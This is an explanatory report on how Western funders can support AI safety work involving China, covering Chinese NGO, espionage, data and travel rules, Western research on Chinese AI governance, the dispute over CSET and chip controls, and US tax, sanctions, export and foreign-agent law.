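To fund a group in Beijing, an American foundation must either open a registered office in mainland China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. The Overseas NGO law, in force since 2017, applies this rule to foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits from outside the mainland, including those from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. EconoTimes described the same two routes in October 2026, so the basic rule seems unchanged.

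| | Registered office | Temporary activity |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A nonprofit that has operated abroad for at least two years | A foreign nonprofit with a suitable Chinese partner |
| Chinese body needed | An official supervisor that agrees to sponsor the office | A state body, official people's organisation, public institution or registered social organisation |
| Police procedure | Registration at provincial level or above | Filing by the partner at least 15 days before the activity |
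| Duration | Continuing, with a plan for each year | Up to one year, then a new filing |
| Money | Through the office's account | Through the partner's account, with separate records |
| Reporting | Annual report with audited accounts | Report soon after the activity ends |

Suppose a foundation wants to fund a workshop in Beijing on testing AI models. Opening an office would be excessive for one workshop, and would first require an official sponsor willing to answer for the office's work. The foundation therefore looks for a partner, perhaps a university, which gets whatever approvals its own superiors require. The two sign an agreement, and the university tells the police the workshop's purpose, place, dates and source of funding. The foundation then pays the university, which keeps separate accounts and reports on the workshop afterwards.

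The law does not list ordinary companies among the permitted partners for a temporary activity, so if Concordia is a company, the foundation would need another institution to make the filing and receive the money, even if Concordia did most of the work. If Concordia is a registered social organisation, it could be the partner itself.

A funder also cannot avoid the law by calling a grant something else. Chinese organisations and individuals may not accept money or commissions from an unregistered foreign nonprofit to carry out its activities in the mainland. The police can stop the work, confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days. Most of this risk falls on the Chinese recipient and little on an American programme officer who stays at home, so the recipient's lawyer and the funder's lawyer should both review the plan.

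Universities have somewhat more room. The law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, and between scientific and engineering research institutes, to other regulations. Oxford and Tsinghua might therefore cooperate without the filing that a private foundation would need. But this exception may not cover a foundation's own activity just because it pays Oxford.

According to EconoTimes, a 2023 amendment to China's Charity Law added a provision that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. This makes it harder for a Chinese charity to present itself to foreign donors as politically neutral, though it does not forbid AI safety research.

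### Espionage and data

China revised its counter-espionage law in 2023, effective that July. The old law covered state secrets and intelligence. The revision added other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", a category it did not clearly define. It also gave investigators broader powers to inspect people's devices and belongings, and let the authorities stop someone from leaving the country if they thought the person might endanger national security abroad.

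Much ordinary policy research consists of asking well-informed people what is going on. A Western think tank might pay a Beijing researcher to find out how a company tests its models or which ministry opposes a new rule. An official could connect either question to national security, even though neither sounds like espionage to an American. In spring 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses, and offices of Capvision, which arranged paid interviews with experts. Although both cases came before the revised law took effect and neither involved AI safety, they gave Chinese experts a good reason to be careful about paid interviews for foreigners.

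Research that uses public documents is the safest, and other people can check it. A funder who wants interviews should let the Chinese partner choose the questions and drop any that seem risky. This will leave gaps in the results, especially about disagreements inside the government.

Rules on sending data abroad are clearer. Organisations need a government security assessment to export "important data", meaning data whose misuse could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Under rules from March 2024, most organisations can send ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment, a standard contract or certification. They need a contract or certification for between 100,000 and a million people, and an assessment for more than a million. Sensitive personal information, such as medical records, requires a contract or certification for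 fewer than 10,000 people and an assessment for 10,000 or more.

The same rules exempt data produced through academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or "important data". Most published benchmarks would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a detailed record of how a model helped with a biological weapon would, so a researcher should get advice before sending one to a colleague abroad.

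New measures on certifying transfers of personal information took effect in January 2026, as did amendments that extended the Cybersecurity Law to AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety. China then introduced export controls on AI. Concordia judged in its October newsletter that these would not end the publication of model weights. But a joint project may involve training methods or unpublished code as well as finished models, so the Chinese partner should check the new controls before sharing any of these, even if the personal data rules don't apply.

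### Permission to travel

Academics at Chinese state universities generally need their employer's permission to travel abroad for work. They may have to submit an invitation and an itinerary and say who is paying, and some employers hold their staff's passports. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that local authorities were collecting the passports of more schoolteachers and other public employees. Practice varies between institutions, so approval can take anywhere from a week to months, and some requests may get no answer.

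In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States unless the trip was urgent. They reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might arrest an executive and use the case in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The newspaper described this as guidance, not a formal ban. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been asked to hand in their passports.

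These reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and the government did not publish an order. They also concern some of China's most valuable AI experts, so they are a poor guide to what a policy researcher may do. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Concordia's staff visited OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. An organiser should still avoid building an American meeting around one engineer from a leading Chinese company.

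### Foreign money and the meaning of "safety"

Chinese officials have long associated foreign-funded nonprofits with political interference. A 2013 Communist Party document known as Document No. 9 warned that Western embassies, media and nonprofits were spreading Western ideas and cultivating opponents of the government. The Overseas NGO law later put foreign nonprofits under the police instead of the ministry that registers Chinese charities. A foreign grant can therefore look suspicious even when the work it funds is harmless.

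A funder's other grants may add to the suspicion. A Chinese official who looked up Coefficient Giving would find its $55 million grant to CSET, the Georgetown centre, and might reasonably ask why a donor to American security research wanted to help safety researchers in Beijing. Coefficient Giving could truthfully answer that it wants to reduce the risk to everyone, but some people will remain unconvinced.

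There is also a dispute about what AI safety is for. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow the development of advanced AI. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) recounts that he also described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called this "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". American companies were ahead, and Amodei had long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, so his proposal to slow down could look like an attempt to keep the lead.

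This suspicion extends beyond officials. Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote that month about a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has to make do with weaker systems. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a passage in which Liu said that advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone and added, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." Liu worried about AI's effects and expected it to overtake his own work within a year, but he kept building it because other companies would do so anyway. He regarded the American companies as part of the danger, so a foreign funder could be wrong to assume that someone with his fears would welcome an American safety campaign.

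The government's list of dangers is different again. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay in September on six main risks of AI, including risks to the security of China's political regime. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was of people using AI to tear society apart, not of AI agents killing everyone.

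A foreign grant for "AI safety" could pay for something the donor opposes. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and that the Party's aims constrain what companies and scientists can do. The same safety programme may test whether a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and whether it refuses to discuss a banned political subject. The grant agreement should therefore name the tests it will fund.

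Others in China are much more open to cooperation. Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A month earlier, Zhao Hai, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for government talks to resume. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* collected these statements and noted that the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, described AI safety as a challenge both countries shared. Western writing about AI risk also has Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reported that an influential account on WeChat, China's main messaging service, warmly and accurately summarised an earlier essay by Amodei the day after it appeared.

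So the subject is not taboo. Chinese officials object most when foreigners seem to be deciding what China may build, and Lim notes that Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards. A funder who proposes joint work on a danger that both governments recognise has a better chance than one who demands a slowdown. Careful wording helps, but it won't remove suspicions that come from the funder's nationality and other projects.

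### Routes left to a funder

Instead of making a grant, a foreign organisation can buy a service from a Chinese group, such as a translation, a set of model tests or a report on Chinese regulation. Both sides then know exactly what the money is for. But a nonprofit customer may still fall under the Overseas NGO law if the contract amounts to carrying out its activities in the mainland. Customers also tend to commission work on questions they already have, which doesn't give the group years of general support to pursue its own. A group that depends on foreign customers may also look like a foreign agent in China.

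Joint research avoids some of these problems if each side pays its own people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is an example of joint research, with 29 authors including Tse and researchers from Oxford. China Focus argues that private foundations can support such cooperation without waiting for a diplomatic agreement. This is true for the Western partner, but the Chinese partner may still need approvals, and the rules on data and exports apply to what it sends. Because the foreign money stays abroad, a Chinese researcher without a salary cannot take part for long. Having one Chinese co-author among many also does not mean that the work will influence Chinese policy.

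Holding meetings outside the mainland lets a funder pay for rooms, interpreters and flights without running an activity in China. Singapore is a natural choice because Concordia has an office there and Tse sits on the steering committee of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which has met there. Hong Kong is closer, but its national security laws may worry some participants. These meetings last only a few days, and Chinese participants still need permission to leave the mainland. Their employers can block the most interesting people or send safer ones instead.

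A funder can also support Chinese students and scholars who are already abroad. A fellowship at a British or Singaporean university pays someone to learn the field full time, and the university can handle the money under local law. The scholar also gains foreign colleagues to contact later. Some fellows will stay abroad, where they can explain China to foreigners but do little inside Chinese laboratories. Those who return may find that a foreign safety donor on their CV attracts the attention of state security officers as well as universities. Before accepting a fellowship, applicants should know who the donor is, whether it will publish the grant and what else it funds.

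## Funding Western research on Chinese AI governance

A grant for research on Chinese AI governance mostly pays the salaries of people who read Chinese and know something about AI. They translate policy documents, identify who drafted rules, interview officials and scholars, and check whether laboratories keep their safety commitments. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *China AI Governance*, such research remains scarce, and work that turns it into practical proposals is even scarcer. The initiative does this research itself, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage.

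Translation comes first, because officials who can't read Chinese otherwise depend on press summaries. A translation shows them what a rule requires, but seldom who wanted it or why. CSET was still translating Chinese documents in 2026, including China's policy on AI in manufacturing and the Communist Party's priorities for its next five-year plan, according to ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), a digest of Chinese writing on technology.

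### Tracing one clause to its source

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, tried to answer those questions by "reverse engineering" two Chinese regulations. He traced each unusual term or requirement back through earlier documents, state media, academic work and interviews. One regulation, from 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the news, videos or products each user sees.

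Most of that regulation is what one would expect from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, whose main job is controlling online content. For example, companies must manually adjust their lists of popular topics to keep them in line with official values. The exception is Article 20, which requires companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, a rule with no obvious connection to censorship.

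Sheehan found a likely origin in a long exposé of food delivery that the magazine Renwu published in September 2020. The companies Meituan and Ele.me had 98% of a market that employed about 6 million drivers. Their algorithms set such short delivery times that drivers ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying the drivers. It went viral, and state media joined the criticism. In July 2021 China's cabinet called on the platforms to improve their algorithms, and seven agencies then told them to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. The internet regulator published its draft in August.

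This order of events suggests a link, but the regulator might have been planning the clause anyway. Sheehan asked advisers who had worked on the draft, and they said the article and the public anger had prompted the clause. He also looked for signs that it had made a difference. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told him that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan said in a public filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. It is less clear whether drivers are better off, and anecdotes suggest that the work is still gruelling.

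This is good evidence by the standards of the field, because the text, the dates and the people involved all support the same conclusion. The interviews are the weakest part, because the advisers are unnamed and may prefer an account in which the regulator listens to the public. The government was not listening to the drivers themselves, since police often detained their strike leaders.

The same method doesn't always show where a policy came from. China's 2022 regulation on AI-generated media uses the odd term "deep synthesis" where officials had previously written "deepfakes". Sheehan traced the term to a 2020 report by the policy institute of Tencent, a technology company with a large entertainment business. The institute complained that "deepfake" gave the technology a bad name. But Sheehan couldn't establish how the new term got into the draft. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials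 may simply have picked it up. The origin of China's registry of algorithms is equally unclear. A Chinese legal scholar had proposed one in 2016, and during the drafting an expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies.

In these cases, Xi Jinping and other top leaders set a general direction, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies fill in the details. The regulator may consult more than a hundred experts on one rule. For a dialogue, a scholar who advises the right bureau may therefore matter more than a better-known one who doesn't. The cases also suggest that Western research can reach Chinese regulators without a meeting. Almost every early article in Chinese state media about deepfakes cited American work, including a video from Carnegie.

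### The main recipients and what they corrected

The oldest of the widely read studies, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018), came from Allan Dafoe's group at Oxford. It challenged four beliefs then common in the West, including that a single top-down plan directed Chinese AI and that China was winning an AI arms race. To test whether China was winning, Ding built an index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities, based on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to tie.

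Ding called the index a first estimate and warned that reliable figures were scarce. The index is much too old to describe China now, but in 2018 it gave people who thought China was ahead a specific estimate to dispute. Ding also found that Chinese writers were starting to discuss AI safety, and described a book from Tencent's institute that called for "strong regulations".

American officials heard from Ding when he testified in 2019 and 2023 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to the commission's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023), his ChinAI newsletter has more than 12,000 subscribers, including "leading policymakers", but witnesses' biographies are usually flattering, and having subscribers is not the same as changing policy. The newsletter was still appearing in mid-2026. That May, *ChinAI Newsletter* ran an issue on "Anthropic's Dogma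 on US-China AI Competition", so Ding does not simply repeat what safety-minded American companies say.

CSET opened the year after Ding's report. CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI* lists Ding, Helen Toner and Elsa Kania among its witnesses at the 2019 hearing. Ding told the commission that the United States had the advantage in foundational AI, while China had done comparatively well at applying AI in business. Toner recommended changes to immigration and technical standards to make the United States more competitive. At the same hearing, CSET was therefore both correcting an exaggerated fear of China and advising Washington on how to stay ahead of it. Officials have probably used CSET's work more than any other recipient's, partly because several of its staff became officials.

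Carnegie's project corrected a different belief, that Chinese scientists and leaders did not share Western worries about extreme risks. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, began with a 2021 paper co-written by Gao Wen, the director of a major laboratory, who had once led a Politburo study session on AI. The paper warned that an AI system able to improve itself would be catastrophic unless people took countermeasures. In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan interpreted this call partly from its place in the text. It appeared in a passage on disasters and public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and a separate section dealt with AI-generated content, so the leaders were unlikely to be thinking only of censorship. Official commentaries on the call differed on its meaning, and Sheehan therefore left open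 which risks the leaders had in mind.

Some of the other evidence is less independent than it looks. Sheehan cited statements that Chinese scientists had signed at IDAIS meetings, and Open Philanthropy has funded both IDAIS and his project. A funder could easily count such a statement twice, as a success for the dialogue and as a research finding about China. Sheehan also cited Zhipu's promise at the 2024 Seoul summit to put safeguards on its models. The frameworks promised there reportedly never appeared, so someone has to track what laboratories do after making such promises.

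Sheehan advised readers to watch for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, and CnAISDA appeared six months later. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sheehan and Carnegie's president as writing that who is winning is one of the questions officials in Washington ask them most often. That is a little discouraging, since Ding tried to answer it in 2018 and suggested that China might not define winning the same way.

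The Oxford China Policy Lab is harder to credit with correcting any particular belief. Scott Singer and Kayla Blomquist co-founded the lab. Blomquist had worked on technology policy as a diplomat at the US mission in China, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Kayla Blomquist*. In *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more*, Hogg reported that colleagues had briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders in a year, and that the British Parliament had published evidence from the lab. The lab has clearly reached officials, but neither fact shows that anyone changed a policy, since Hogg was its head of policy engagement and parliamentary committees publish most of the evidence they accept.

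The lab may do more good by training people. Singer now co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative with Sheehan, and another of the initiative's researchers, Zilan Qian, also works at GovAI. The field was already this small in 2018, when Ding's acknowledgements included Toner, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, and Brian Tse, who later founded Concordia AI. These ties mean that a donor who supports several of these organisations does not get an independent opinion from each.

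### The charge that CSET promoted confrontation

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, a February 2024 article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, Jacob Davis blamed a network of think tanks funded by effective altruists. He alleged that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, and that such think tanks had used their access to the White House to promote a hawkish line.

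Davis had set out much of the evidence in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). Longtermists consider improving the distant future a moral priority, and many of them worry about AI. Jason Matheny, who led CSET in its early years, had worked at a longtermist institute in Oxford. He urged Congress to control exports of chipmaking equipment in September 2020 and held senior technology posts at the White House from 2021 to 2022. Saif Khan wrote repeatedly for CSET in favour of chip controls, argued for them before the Senate in March 2021 and joined the National Security Council the next month. Kevin Wolf, a former export control official who became a CSET fellow, praised the controls to Congress after they were introduced.

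Transformer supports the main point, citing a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which had also funded CSET, so it had little reason to exaggerate the centre's role.

Other parts of the case are weaker. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), and Wolf became a fellow only in February 2022, so the fellowship can hardly explain the controls' design. Davis also said that in 2019 a national commission advised staying two generations ahead of China in chips, but the commission gave that advice in its 2021 final report. The administration also did not need effective altruists to persuade it that AI mattered, since The Wire China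 reports that officials considered America's lead critical for national security.

Effective altruists have debated the charge among themselves. In a forum discussion, *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, one critic rejected Davis's claims that the controls had wrecked supply chains and failed to slow China, but accepted that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and that the controls had made relations worse. The critic thought that whether CSET had been right depended on how one saw the risks of AI.

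A better defence of CSET is that its early work made Washington less afraid. Some effective altruists remember CSET showing that China was less advanced than people in Washington believed, and the 2019 testimony is consistent with that. Its publications were also never uniformly hawkish. Khan called for chip controls in his Senate testimony, but he also recommended looking for ways to work with China to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom. After the controls took effect, CSET's Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise wrote about their limits with Kupchan in *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*.

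This defence answers the accusation of general hostility but not the one about chips, because a researcher can think that China is behind and want to keep it there. People from CSET argued for chip controls, then moved into government and worked on them, so that part of Davis's charge is supported. "Carefully directed" goes further than the evidence, because jobs and publications show influence but don't show that CSET as an institution, let alone its donor, gave instructions. Some on the political right have also drawn conclusions from similar facts about who funded whom, as in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

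Open Philanthropy paid both for contact with China and for research that American officials used to compete with it. Its grant descriptions do little to explain why it funded both. Good Ventures, for example, places the 2025 Carnegie grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" without discussing how it fits with the others. A donor could consistently fund both if it thought that slowing China's progress gives everyone more time to make AI safe and that dialogue reduces the remaining danger.

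Coefficient Giving's grants for research and for dialogues may still have worked against each other. At the 2024 Geneva talks, the Chinese side wanted to discuss export controls instead of extreme risks. If people from CSET helped bring about those controls, the donor's funding for CSET made the dialogues it also funded more difficult. That tradeoff may have been justified, but Chinese participants and other donors could better judge it if Coefficient Giving explained its reasoning in one place.

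### Choices for a funder

A think tank in Washington can answer an official's question within days, and its staff may go on to write the policy. CSET shows that this can work well, but also that donors can't choose which policy the staff will write. University researchers have more freedom to spend a year on something no official has asked about. The distinction is blurry in practice, since CSET is part of Georgetown University. A funder who wants to change decisions in the next year should probably choose a think tank. If the goal is to have more people able to do this work in ten years, the funder should choose a university and pay for language training as well.

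Findings should normally be public so that other researchers can check them and Chinese readers can point out mistakes. Brookings' early briefings for Good Ventures were private, so only the donor learned from them. The drawback of publishing is that anyone can use the results, including people who want a policy the funder opposes. Some details also need protection. Sheehan could not safely have named the advisers who told him about the delivery clause. A funder shouldn't press for such names, but it could ask a second researcher to hear them in confidence.

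Chinese co-authors know which offices matter and catch errors that a foreigner would miss. They also carry most of the risk under China's counter-espionage law, and may have to leave out disagreements inside the government, which are often the most interesting part. Some American officials will distrust a paper with an author from a Chinese state university. A Chinese co-author is well worth having for a study of published safety tests, but if the subject is which ministry blocked a rule, it is kinder to ask Chinese experts for informal comments, and only if they are comfortable giving them.

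### Where the research goes wrong

Researchers who work only from documents can misunderstand a rule even when they translate it correctly. China's algorithm registry is formally a filing system, which in China normally just keeps a record. Sheehan found that in 2023 regulators began withholding acceptance of generative AI filings until they were satisfied that the model was safe. This made the registry work much like a licensing system, though the new regulation on generative AI had not explicitly changed the process. A draft standard later set pass marks, such as acceptable answers to more than 90% of sensitive prompts.

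Translation can also change how alarming a text sounds. The official English version of the Party's 2024 decision uses the phrase "oversight systems" for AI safety, but Sheehan thinks a more direct translation would be "supervision and regulation system", which sounds much more like new law. Transformer points out that the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI) means something closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An American who reads "AGI" in a translated speech may picture a race to superintelligence when the speaker meant software that is useful in many industries.

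Losing access to China makes these mistakes harder to catch. Drafting happens mostly in private, and without conversations with the advisers, Sheehan's explanation of the delivery clause would have remained a plausible guess. A researcher who can no longer travel or interview people safely can keep translating and counting papers, and the output may look much the same to a donor. Donors could ask how many people in China a team spoke to in the past year, and whether any of them changed the team's mind. Meetings in other countries can replace some of this access, and Singer's Track II work presumably helps Carnegie's research. But people who depend on access may also be less critical of those who provide it.

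The pressure to please Washington is harder to see from outside. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. Even Sheehan introduces his study of Chinese regulation as something the United States needs if it is serious about competing. This framing does not change his findings about delivery drivers, but it may affect who reads them and what those readers want from them. Elsewhere, Sheehan has complained that foreigners tend either to dismiss China's AI rules as meaningless or to use them as a political prop. In 2024 he was still correcting the belief that orders from the top shape everything, six years after Ding had called it a myth.

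AI safety donors would probably rather hear that China worries about extreme risks and isn't racing to build AGI. An article in Transformer argues that the race to AGI is largely American, and notes that China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy never mentions AGI. But it also reports that China promises in its latest five-year plan to explore paths to general AI, and that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build it. Funders should ask for evidence against whichever conclusion they prefer.

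Mistakes in Washington can also hurt the people in China whom these donors hope to help. Sacks attended a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

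## Meeting US legal limits and political suspicion

US law lets an American foundation pay for nearly all the work described so far, even a grant to a nonprofit in Beijing, if the foundation checks who gets the money and keeps the right records. Political reactions are less predictable. In 2026 Republican politicians accused a series of American nonprofits of helping China by opposing AI data centres, and Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism. Few of these attacks concerned dialogues with Chinese scientists, but some of the reasoning behind them would also apply to dialogues.

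### Paying a foreign organisation

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, owe tax on a grant to a foreign organisation unless the grant meets one of several tests. The US tax authority, the IRS, sets out the usual tests. The easiest is met if the IRS has already recognised the foreign group as a public charity. Otherwise, the foundation can get an "equivalency determination", in which a lawyer, accountant or licensed tax adviser reviews the group and advises in writing that it would qualify as a public charity. The foundation can generally rely on that advice for two tax years.

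The remaining route is expenditure responsibility, and the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* explains the steps. The foundation first looks into the group's history and managers, closely enough that a reasonable person would trust it with the money. An officer of the group then signs an agreement to repay anything spent on other purposes, report every year, let the foundation inspect its books, and not use the money for lobbying or elections. The foundation's annual return must list the group's name and address, the amount and purpose of the grant, and how much the group has spent.

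Missing any of these steps makes the grant taxable. The IRS cites a foundation that lost its case because it left a grant off its return, even though it later filed a corrected return. The first tax is 20% of the grant, or $40,000 on a $200,000 grant. If the foundation doesn't correct the violation, it owes a further tax of 100% of the grant.

Grantmakers often choose expenditure responsibility because an equivalency determination requires so much information at the start, according to the Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility*. But they then have to collect reports until the grantee has spent all the money, which can take several years.

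The tax rules make an exception for foreign governments, treating their agencies and "instrumentalities" like public charities, so a foundation can pay them for charitable purposes without expenditure responsibility. A lawyer would have to confirm that a particular Chinese university or laboratory qualifies. If it does, a grant to that state body would involve less paperwork than one to an independent nonprofit, but it would be much harder to defend in Washington.

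A private foundation can leave a sensitive grant off its website, but it must list the grant on its tax return, which is public. Anyone looking for unpublicized American grants to Chinese groups could search these returns for Chinese addresses. They would miss gifts from individuals and grants from public charities, whose returns generally don't name foreign recipients.

### Sanctions and the Entity List

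The Treasury's main sanctions list is the strictest of the US lists. Without permission, Americans may not pay or provide services to anyone on it, or to any organisation at least half owned by listed people. The ban also applies abroad, and giving a listed person a free flight or hotel room would break it. An organiser therefore needs to check each guest's name as well as the institutions.

The Commerce Department's Entity List is much narrower. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the list adds licence requirements to exports, re-exports and transfers when a listed organisation is a party to the transaction. It does not forbid Americans from meeting a listed organisation's staff, discussing policy with them or signing a statement with them, though people sometimes assume it does. In 2019 the IEEE, an international association of engineers,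 stopped employees of Huawei, a listed company, from reviewing papers, then reversed the decision within days after hearing from the Commerce Department.

The Commerce Department has already put one participant in the scientists' dialogues on the Entity List. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute, took part in the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024, and the department added it to the list a year later (Federal Register, 2025). It was one of 80 organisations from several countries listed for activities contrary to US national security and foreign policy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

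The academy objected to its listing, arguing that its research is publicly accessible and that it has taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng's report on China Daily's website, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025). It called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis", according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). Taking part in a dialogue evidently doesn't protect an institution from being listed. Removing a name is also harder than adding one, because the committee of officials that decides needs a unanimous vote to remove a name but only a majority to add it.

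The academy's scientists can still attend a later meeting, speak and sign. Because the academy is listed, the organiser would need a licence before giving it American goods, software or unpublished technology, which can include even an ordinary laptop. A co-host is more likely than a guest to need shared equipment and files, so choosing an unlisted co-host is simpler. IDAIS had different partners when it met in Shanghai in July 2025, but the change of city is enough to explain that.

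In January 2025 the Commerce Department also added several companies in the Zhipu group to its Entity List (Federal Register, 2025). Senior people from Zhipu had signed two IDAIS statements the year before. Organisers should therefore recheck the list before every meeting, even for regular guests.

### When talking counts as exporting or lobbying

Under US export rules, an American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen has exported it to China, even if both are in San Francisco, unless the listener is a permanent US resident. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use particular goods, such as an advanced chip, or software, so it does not include opinions about how to regulate AI.

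The rules don't cover published information or the results of basic research that researchers are free to publish. A talk counts as published if the interested public could attend, but a private dialogue under the Chatham House Rule doesn't meet that condition. A scientist who describes an unpublished method there may need a licence, depending on the technology. The safest course is to discuss only what is already public, which is close to the test Guest and Williams recommend for choosing topics.

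The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political work in the United States at the request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign principal. A foreign principal can be a private organisation as well as a government. An American foundation does not become a foreign agent by paying a Chinese group, and an American does not become one by hearing an idea from a Chinese professor and later recommending it to Congress.

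An American organiser could run into legal trouble by pressing Congress to relax export controls at a Chinese partner's request, even without payment. The law exempts genuine academic and scientific work, but not political work by academics. Organisers who take a dialogue's ideas to officials should therefore decide for themselves whom to brief and what to recommend, and keep a record of how they decided.

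### $200,000 for Beijing or for Singapore

A private foundation with $200,000 could support a Beijing nonprofit for a year or pay an American public charity to hold a three-day meeting in Singapore.

| | Beijing nonprofit | Meeting in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| US tax | Equivalency determination or expenditure responsibility | Ordinary grant to a US charity |
| Sanctions | Check the group, its managers and its bank | Check every guest and supplier |
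| Entity List | Check the group and its research partners | Check the guests' employers |
| Technology | Rules cover anything sent to Beijing | Rules cover what Americans bring or explain |
| Chinese law | Police filing or a registered office | Permission for guests to travel |
| Foundation's tax return | Names the Chinese group | Names the American charity |

The Beijing grant may put the recipient in a difficult position, because American tax law requires it to promise a foreign funder access to its books, while Chinese law makes people nervous about giving documents to foreigners. The foundation and the recipient should agree on which records the foundation will see before they sign. They have some freedom over the wording, since the IRS's *Grants by private foundations* allows terms that suit foreign law or custom.

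The Singapore meeting is simpler to fund mainly because the recipient is American. If the foundation gave the money to a Singaporean university instead, it would need to obtain an equivalency determination or exercise expenditure responsibility, unless the university counted as a government body. The foundation cannot avoid these requirements for the Beijing grant by telling an American charity to pass the money on, because the tax rules treat the money as a grant to the Beijing recipient. Sanctions and export controls also apply in Singapore.

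At the prices Founders Pledge gives, $200,000 would pay for one typical session. A foundation that has never made a foreign grant would probably do better to start with a session. A foundation that already has the lawyers and a Chinese group it trusts can manage the Beijing grant, and would get a year's work for its money instead of a three-day session.

### The 2023 complaint about Open Philanthropy

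Obeying these laws does not protect a funder from political criticism. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through a nonprofit called Horizon. Three senators who led on AI legislation for then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

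The complaint was that one donor with a strong view of AI risk had gained too much influence over the people writing the rules. It was about American legislation, and contact with China played no real part in it. The reporters had documents, interviews and the fellows' own biographies, so the placements are well established, but it is harder to show how much the fellows changed any bill.

Right-wing outlets later took up the theme. Ben Buchanan, who went from Georgetown to the Biden White House, responded in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The article also reports that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, moved his stake in Anthropic,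 reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. The transfer addresses the charge that he might profit personally from AI policy, but not that he has too much influence over it.

### Two Chinese experts on a Senate panel

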